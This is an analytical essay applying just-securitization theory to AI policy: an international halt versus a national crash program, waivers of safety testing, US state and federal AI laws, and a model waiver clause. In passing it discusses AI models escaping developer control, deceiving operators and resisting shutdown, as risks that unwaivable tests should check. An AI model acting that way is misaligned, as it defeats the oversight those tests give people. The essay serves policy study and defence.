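1. Just reason: an objective existential threat must endanger, with sufficiently high probability, the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals.
2. Just referent: the referent object must deserve protection, which human beings always do, but a state does only if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
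3. Right intention: the securitizing actor must sincerely intend to protect that referent object.
4. Proportionality: the expected good must exceed the expected harm, and the only good that counts is protection from the threat.
5. Chance of success: securitization must be more likely to work than less harmful alternatives.

Three more apply while it is under way:

6. Appropriateness: the measures must fit the threat and address nothing else.
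7. Necessity: officials must expect the measures to work, choose the least harmful ones, and do the referent object less harm than it would suffer without them.
8. Discrimination: those who carry out the measures must respect certain human rights.

The last three concern ending it:

9. Timing: a just securitization must end once the threat is gone, and an unjust one must end immediately.
10. Action: officials should preferably announce the end in public, and should drop the security language and the measures at once.
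11. Long-term aim: they should repair the damage, so that the emergency does not start again.

### A halt and a crash program

Suppose that the major powers agree to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. They inspect data centers without notice, seize chips from companies that break the rules, and threaten to use force against countries that refuse to take part. Alternatively, suppose that one government launches a crash program to build superintelligence before its rival. It takes over the leading AI companies, classifies their research and waives any safety test that causes a delay. (Milder versions of both, such as an ordinary treaty or a large research budget, would be normal politics and would not need Floyd's criteria.)

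The halt has a more straightforward just reason than the crash program. Its supporters fear that a company will build a system nobody can control. Floyd's theory covers threats that people cause without meaning harm, so the company's good intentions don't matter. Supporters of the crash program have to show that a rival could build superintelligence and would probably use it to destroy their country or its political order. Losing markets or influence is not enough, which rules out much of what politicians say about the AI race.

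The halt's referent object is also easier to justify, since the halt protects human beings. A democratic state may well qualify too, but it has to respect the needs of outsiders, and a program that risks everyone's lives hardly does that. The program's defenders could answer that the rival is already risking those lives.

Either proposal could fail the test of intention. A company might support a halt to preserve its lead, and officials who talk about survival may mainly want dominance.

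Under Floyd's version of proportionality, supporters of the crash program can't count the diseases that superintelligence might cure as a benefit, because curing them is not the purpose of the emergency measures. Supporters of the halt, however, must treat any delay to those cures as a harm. They also have to count the risk of war, so bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country would be very hard to justify, but inspections might be proportionate.

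The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objected that requiring a chance of success would condemn the American slave revolts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which had almost no hope of succeeding. Floyd replied that securitization only has to offer a better chance than the milder options. A halt could therefore meet the criterion even if it would probably collapse, provided that safety review and voluntary agreements were even less likely to prevent a catastrophe. The crash program has to make the country more likely to survive, and winning the race does that only if the winner can control what it builds.

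#### Waiving tests during an emergency

*Just Conduct in Securitization* (Floyd, 2019) rules out measures, including waivers, that go further than the threat requires or that target a different issue. Under these rules, a halt could not justify shutting down medical imaging software, and a crash program could not justify suspending unrelated labor laws.

Necessity is even more relevant, because it requires that a measure not harm the referent object more than forgoing the measure would. A test for loss of control protects the same nation that the crash program is supposed to protect. Officials could justify waiving the test only if they had good evidence that the delay was more dangerous to the country than the untested system. The claim that China will get there first is not sufficient evidence, because it doesn't show how dangerous the system is. They could more easily justify waiving a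 procurement rule that slows the program.

The human rights requirement would forbid either government from imprisoning researchers without trial. It would probably also forbid forcing scientists to work on the crash program.

#### Ending the emergency

It is hard to say when the measures in either proposal should end. The threat would never quite go away, because people could still build superintelligence after years of a halt, and doing so might become cheaper. The 2025 superintelligence statement partly solves this by tying the end of its proposed ban to scientific consensus and public support. A halt that lasted for decades would have to become ordinary law.

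The crash program is worse in this respect, because the rival will probably keep working after it loses. The winner would then have a reason to continue the emergency, perhaps by attacking the rival's laboratories. To repair relations, as Floyd asks, the winner would have to give the loser believable assurances about a technology that could overpower it.

Fiona de Londras, a law professor, gives an example of an international emergency that did not end. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. Committees, databases and further obligations followed, and de Londras sees little prospect of reversing them. She also observes that governments can use international rules to get around political resistance at home. Governments could do the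 same with a halt imposed through the Security Council, accepting it first and then asking their parliaments to approve it.

### How certain must the danger be?

Floyd doesn't say what probability is "sufficiently high", which makes the criterion unusually hard to apply to AI. Estimates of the probability of human extinction are generally poor. *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* found no single best method, and reported that people who study existential risk often use badly made estimates when better ones exist.

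*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) discusses the best-known estimate, the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's estimate includes permanent dystopias and collapses from which civilization never recovers, though journalists often report it as the chance of extinction. In 2020, Ord thought that AI contributed the most to the total, and also called it the most speculative of the major risks. AI agents have since broken into real companies, which makes dangerous abilities much less speculative but doesn't show how likely they are to lead to extinction.

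Expected-value arguments can make the problem worse. Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to establish the study of existential risk, has argued that even the tiniest reduction in the risk is worth more than saving a billion lives, because so many people might live in the future. If proportionality is judged this way, almost any harm to living people would be acceptable. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a risk should pass some threshold of plausibility before anyone acts on it. Counting only people who are alive now would also help, and would still leave a very strong case for preventing extinction.

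Small errors can reverse the verdict on the crash program. Take some made-up numbers. Without the program, there is a 10% chance that somebody's AI escapes control and destroys the country. If that doesn't happen, there is a 10% chance that a rival destroys the country with AI. The country's chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The program cuts the danger from the rival to 2%, but haste makes a loss of control more likely:

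| Chance of losing control | Country's chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.85 × 0.98 = 83% |
| 20% | 0.80 × 0.98 = 78% |

The program improves the country's chances if the risk of losing control is below about 17%, and reduces them otherwise. Nobody can estimate that risk to within a few percentage points. Even a favorable result would show only that the program was better than doing nothing, but Floyd asks for a comparison with every less harmful alternative.

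The rival's intentions are uncertain as well. Rataj, in a thesis at Central European University, argues that Floyd's theory doesn't account for how hard it is to judge another state's abilities and plans. A government may build weapons only for defense, but its neighbor can't be sure of that and builds its own. A crash program could push a hesitant rival into racing, and so create the threat that was supposed to justify the program. A halt carries less of this risk, though a country that refused inspections for ordinary reasons might seem to be hiding something.

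### When permission becomes a duty

Meeting the criteria permits a government to securitize but does not require it to. In the 2024 book chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that securitization becomes a duty when it is also a last resort. This means that someone has tried the feasible, less harmful options at least once and they have failed.

Floyd acknowledges the objection that it seems odd to let a government choose a worse option when securitization is already the best one. The answer is partly that moral choice has value in itself, and partly that predictions are weaker evidence than results. A government that has tried diplomacy and failed no longer has to guess whether it would work. Trying milder options may also reduce the threat that emergency measures would later have to address.

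By this standard, the US government probably has no duty yet to impose a coercive halt. It has relied on voluntary federal testing since January 2025, so it can't say that mandatory review has failed. A government that had never offered its rival a verifiable agreement would have an even weaker case for a duty to start a crash program.

But "try it once" is dangerous advice if the first failure kills everyone. Floyd allows for cases in which the evidence is already good enough, as when missiles are in the air and it is too late for diplomacy. People who expect superintelligence within a year or two could say that AI is such a case, but experts still disagree about whether a superintelligence would escape control, whereas radar can track a missile. Smaller failures could provide some of the missing evidence. If models that had passed mandatory tests kept escaping their developers' control,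 the argument for a duty to halt would become much stronger.

Floyd's *The Duty to Secure* (2024) concludes that even mandatory securitization is a necessary evil, and that decision-makers should focus on removing the sources of insecurity.

### Reasons for distrust when the danger is real

Wæver's preference for desecuritization applies to real threats too. *Symposium introduction* quotes his warning that every securitization has bad effects: measures come to seem unavoidable, fewer options stay open, and a small elite gains power. All of these could be worse when the danger is real, because fewer people will object. Wæver's 1995 essay also relays a warning that security is a conservative idea, used to defend whatever exists whether or not it deserves defending. A crash program would certainly protect the current leaders in AI from competition, and a halt might too.

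According to Taureck, Wæver wants security analysts to help create as little insecurity and violence as possible, even if this occasionally means using "the dubious instrument of securitisation". Wæver's view is best understood as a strong presumption against declaring emergencies, which a good enough case for halting AI development could overcome.

Cremer and Kemp support the presumption with evidence of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to disasters by seizing emergency powers and hiding what they do with them. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after the researchers accounted for the size and severity of the disasters. Other differences between governments might explain this result, so it doesn't prove that the powers caused the additional deaths. Their nuclear example is stronger. The danger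 of a sudden attack was real, but the United States responded by giving the president alone the ability to launch its nuclear weapons and building up a huge system of secrecy, and the public lost much of its control.

Cremer and Kemp also worry about who defines the danger. Most existential risk research is done in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires fund much of it. Cremer and Kemp argue that a small group with unusual values should not decide which risks humanity takes. Bostrom, for example, has considered a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone from building a catastrophic technology. He presented this as a possible response to an extreme situation, but an aspiring dictator could find the idea useful.

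This criticism is a stronger objection to a crash program than to a halt. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field dismisses moratoria too easily and prefers to build safe technology first. They cite the 1976 treaty banning hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research, as evidence that governments can restrain a technology. They want citizens' assemblies to consider such proposals, and expect ordinary people to be more cautious than their governments.

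Advocates of emergency measures can reply that an assembly takes months to organize, and that voters who rank AI below unemployment may not push for caution. Democratic governments can also use emergency powers well. Floyd thinks the Covid-19 pandemic cast doubt on the belief that desecuritization is always better, because it had killed more than five million people by the time she wrote and lockdowns had saved lives.

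The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials in an emergency will work through a list of moral criteria. Floyd answers that they often have more time than they claim. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law. With AI, governments have had years of warning. They could ask the public now what evidence would justify a halt, before anyone has to decide in a hurry.

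### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears (2020) thought the greater danger was leaving security to nations, and in *Existential Security* proposed a kind of security policy that takes humankind as its referent object and looks several generations ahead. The main threats in this framework come from human activity. Because armies and deterrence offer little protection against them, Sears wanted states to rely on mutual restraint and making societies more resilient.

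This argument for existential warnings is both moral and practical. If a danger threatens everyone, a policy that protects one nation by endangering the rest is unfair to outsiders and may not save that nation. Sears also accepted that declaring an existential threat can legitimize exceptional measures, and hoped to use that power to make governments take shared dangers seriously.

Hobson and Corry admire the attempt but doubt that the language of security changes so easily. It developed around states, and people who apply it to the whole planet may still think in terms of borders, enemies and secrets. They also distrust the word "humanity". Colonial powers excluded many people from it, and governments have since used it to justify wars. Hobson and Corry fear that "a global security elite", working through the existing hierarchy of states, will decide what humanity needs.

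A halt to AI development could easily let the United States and China keep their most powerful existing models, forbid other countries to build comparable ones, and choose the inspectors. Poorer countries would then depend on the two governments that had created most of the danger. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar imbalance, since it recognizes five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons.

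Sears's supporters could reply that extinction would be bad for everyone, even if people disagree about what a good future looks like. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree with this. An unequal halt is a reason to demand a fairer one, with inspectors from many countries and limits on the leading powers' own models. Continuing without a halt would be unequal too, because a few companies would go on imposing a risk on billions of people who have no say in it.

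Hobson and Corry's criticism is harder to answer when the emergency has no clear end. Lewis-Jones applies Sears's approach to nuclear weapons and concludes that humanity is already in an "emergency condition". If so, the emergency has lasted for most of a century, and almost any government could have cited it to justify almost any measure. Floyd's criteria would help because they would rule out measures that fail to reduce the threat, even if it is real and continuing.

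## How to ask for review that is hard to waive

Floyd's criteria bind only the officials who choose to follow them, but legislators can write similar limits into law. Advocates can decide which laws to ask for and how to describe the danger. They can try to keep AI in normal politics by asking for ordinary regulation, or they can accept that governments will treat AI as a security matter and ask for limits on what officials may do in the name of security.

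### Four kinds of desecuritization

Wæver generally advised desecuritizing, but scholars have used that word for quite different things. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), Lene Hansen sorts these uses into stabilization, replacement, rearticulation and silencing.

Stabilization is the détente that Wæver meant. The conflict remains, but each side accepts the other as legitimate and stops treating every dispute as a matter of survival. The United States and China could keep competing in AI while their testers compared methods for catching a model that deceives its operators. Scientists could still warn about extinction. The arrangement would be fragile, though, and Hansen notes that stabilization tends to protect whoever already holds power.

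In replacement, one threat leaves the security agenda as another arrives. Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran became less of a security matter while northern Iraq became more of one. An advocate who stops talking about extinction and starts talking about Chinese hackers is attempting a replacement. This might lead to more tests of models' hacking skills, but probably not to more tests of whether models obey their operators. It also encourages officials to think about competition with a rival, which is the usual reason they see a test as a delay.

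Rearticulation means offering a political solution to the danger. Hansen's examples include the border between Denmark and Germany, which the two countries fought over twice in the nineteenth century. A referendum in 1920 and later policies on minorities gradually turned it into an ordinary border. For AI, advocates would warn about loss of control and then ask for duties, deadlines and a budget to address it. This comes close to riskification and suits safety review best. Hansen warns that people can present a problem as solved when it isn't, and a law that produced only paperwork could make loss of control look solved in this way.

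Silencing would remove the warning altogether. Hansen cites Megan MacKenzie's study of Sierra Leone after its civil war, where aid programs treated male former fighters as a danger to the peace and paid for their return to civilian life. The programs described women who had fought as victims, and these women missed out on the money. If advocates stopped mentioning loss of control to avoid alarming anyone, legislators could easily leave tests for it out of a law or budget.

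Hansen also considers a "strategic time-out", in which an issue becomes a technical matter that hardly anyone debates. Funding for a disease with a cheap cure might be safer that way. The risks of AI have no comparable fix, and if only engineers followed the testing, few people would notice a waiver.

### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have chosen something like rearticulation. Their laws apply mainly to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

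AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the state law, defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Legislators in all three states therefore kept the concern about loss of control without calling it a threat to human survival.

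SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours and creates a state office that can write further rules. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that from 2028 the auditor must report whether each large developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

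None of these laws requires a model to pass a test before release. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

#### Who can make exceptions?

Under the California and New York laws, no official can excuse a company from its own framework, but the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company worried about a Chinese competitor could drop a test this way and explain afterwards that speed mattered. In effect, companies rather than officials now hold the power to waive, although the public would at least find out.

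States can also accept federal rules in place of their own. California and New York allow this for incident reports, though New York still asks for copies. Illinois allows it more broadly, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, if the federal rules on incidents, risk reduction and audits are at least equivalent. If a federal agency kept such a rule but waived it for one company, that company might argue that it still complied with federal law, and therefore with state law. The California and New York laws do not clearly settle this.

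#### How they treat national security

Companies may black out parts of their published documents to protect national security. They have to explain the redactions as far as security permits and keep the originals for five years. Illinois's auditors can see the originals, but a late draft of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would let companies forbid them to take notes or copies.

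All three laws also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so they hardly apply to the military's own use of AI. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 has a further exception where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. The Pentagon could write a contract that forbids a company from publishing something California requires, and the contract would prevail without anyone having to make a finding, tell a legislature or set an end date.

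Congress could also use a security claim to override the state laws entirely. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should regulate AI instead of the states because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations. They want Congress to act decisively, but others could use the same argument to override the state laws and put little in their place. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that negotiators dropped an attempt to override state AI laws shortly before the last annual defense bill passed. They think the next bill could include another attempt.

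### Accepting the security frame and limiting it

Security agencies already run much of the federal review. Executive Order 14409 set up the voluntary testing. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking. A president can also cancel a review created this way.

Rasser wants Congress to pass a law creating a review agency. The agency would normally have 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, and outside experts would validate the results. If there were a credible and acute threat, it could investigate for 72 hours and then order temporary measures, but it would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. Companies could challenge an order in court, and the order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

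The remedies would depend on the danger. A developer might have to patch a narrow flaw and monitor the model, but a more serious flaw could lead to restricted access. Officials would therefore have had milder options for Anthropic's models in June.

To protect the agency from industry and politicians, Rasser proposes fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, conflict-of-interest rules, and funding from Congress instead of company fees. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing center that would supply the agency's technical staff, has only about 30 people.

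Most of Rasser's limits protect companies from a government that restricts too much, so they need some changes to stop it from waiving review too much. When a waiver lapses, the test should become compulsory again, just as a model returns to the market when a restriction lapses. The burden of proof should also fall on the official who wants to skip the test.

A shortage of staff can have the same effect as a waiver. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release, but developers may release them anyway if CAISI doesn't finish in time. An administration could defeat that requirement by cutting CAISI's budget, without mentioning China.

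The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests smaller fixes to Trump's order. Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models.

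These changes would make errors and favoritism easier to spot. But the research centers depend on government contracts, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the Pentagon. The testing would also remain voluntary.

Congress has considered stronger powers. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would combine independent audits with an emergency power. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which gives little guidance on when an emergency has begun. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and officials could count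 an advantage over China as a benefit.

### A sample waiver clause

Congress has already limited one kind of waiver. The defense act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days if it waives its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must give the reason and expected duration, and it must be unclassified, although it can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if it extends the waiver. The requirement also covers only that policy, so it does not apply to most of the testing rules that the Barrier Removal Board could waive.

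A law on AI testing could go further. Suppose that a government agency has to test powerful new models before anyone uses them, including the armed forces. The waiver clause might contain these rules:

1. Only the head of the testing agency may waive a test, and only at the written request of a cabinet member. Neither may delegate the decision.
2. The agency head must find in writing that a specific harm is likely before the test could finish, that this model would help to prevent it, that no tested model would do, and that skipping the test is less dangerous than waiting. The testers must attach their own opinion.
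3. A waiver covers one model and one use for 30 days. The agency head may renew it once, on new evidence, and after that only the legislature may extend it. Testing continues in the meantime, and if the waiver ends before the model passes, its use must stop.
4. The legislature must receive the finding within 72 hours, in a form that it can publish, with any secrets in an annex. If the notice is late, the waiver ends.
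5. Nobody may waive tests of whether the model deceives its operators or evades their control, whether they can shut it down, or whether it helps people make weapons of mass destruction.

Now imagine that a foreign government is attacking the country's power grid. The defense secretary wants to use a new, untested model to find and repair the grid's weaknesses.

The secretary might first ask a friendly board inside the department to approve this, but the first rule prevents that. The president could still pressure the agency head or appoint a more obliging one. Fixed terms would help if the courts upheld them.

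A general claim about a race with China would fail the second rule, because it doesn't identify a harm that will happen before the test ends. The grid attack might satisfy it. The secretary would probably have the most trouble showing that no tested model is good enough, since an older model may be adequate even though the newest is usually better. The testers' opinion matters here because an agency head who overrules them leaves a record of it.

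After 30 days the secretary could say that the attackers are still active. That could justify one renewal, but after 60 days legislators would have to vote. Officials might instead request a new waiver for a slightly updated model, so the law should treat minor updates as the same model.

They would also object that publishing anything helps the enemy. The annex deals with most of that objection, because the agency only has to make public which test it waived, why, and until when. Hansen explains why some publicity is important. Securitization can keep information from the public, and people who don't know about an emergency measure can't demand that it end.

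The fifth rule would probably face the most pressure. The department might call its use of the model a "trial", or run an easy test of its own and say the model passed. The law should therefore let the testing agency choose the methods, and it should cover trials on real systems, because a model that escaped control inside the power grid could do more damage than the attackers.

Tests that nobody can waive must also be quick. Rasser thinks an agency could check a specific claim within 72 hours because it would already have results from its standing reviews. The agency would have no such results for a completely new model, so developers would have to give the agency access before they finished training.

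A clause can't make officials want a test, but advocates can explain why they should. For example, a general who thinks extinction is science fiction still has good reasons to want to know whether a model will obey orders.

### Would ordinary language win weaker rules?

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before training a model, to build in the ability to shut it down completely. After the governor vetoed it, Senator Scott Wiener returned with SB 53, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as a step back from direct mandates toward transparency. New York also softened its law before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature narrowed the group of companies with additional duties.

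Disclosure will not satisfy people who want someone to keep dangerous models off the market. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for giving CAISI that job. Whether a weaker law is worth accepting depends partly on how much more likely it is to pass, as in the earlier break-even calculation. SB 1047 was stronger than SB 53, but it never became law. Illinois then added audits to the kind of law California had passed, so a modest law can be a starting point.

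Advocates can also describe the danger in full and ask for an ordinary law. Events may affect the outcome more than the advocates' wording does. A forum post about the FRONTIER Act, *Congress moves at tech pace*, claims that skepticism about AI oversight fell sharply within a week.

### Could strict rules block a justified response?

In the power grid example, a three-day test could lead to deaths. The sample clause allows that risk for a few tests, and legislators who find it too high could shorten the list of tests. Even Wæver allowed for securitizing "in order to block the worst". If the law offers no workable exception, officials may stretch another law to get one, as they arguably did with export controls in June.

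Rasser's proposal would write an emergency power into law, which would make orders like the June restriction harder to challenge in court because Congress would have authorized them. That is a good reason to define the emergency much more precisely than the FRONTIER Act does, and to let courts review orders quickly. The advocacy group ARI also wants prompt judicial review, and would keep emergency orders as a backup to binding standards.

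### Can't a legislature just change the law?

A legislature can change a law that requires review, sometimes very quickly, as with the PATRIOT Act. It can also do so without an emergency, as New York did when it replaced the original RAISE Act. No waiver clause can stop a later legislature from repealing the law that contains it.

But repealing a law takes a public text and recorded votes, while an official can grant a waiver in private. Repeal also takes longer, which gives opponents time to organize, and some emergencies end before a bill can pass. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. For AI testing, legislators could make the tests permanent and have the power to waive them expire instead. The tests would then continue without waivers if legislators failed to agree on anything.
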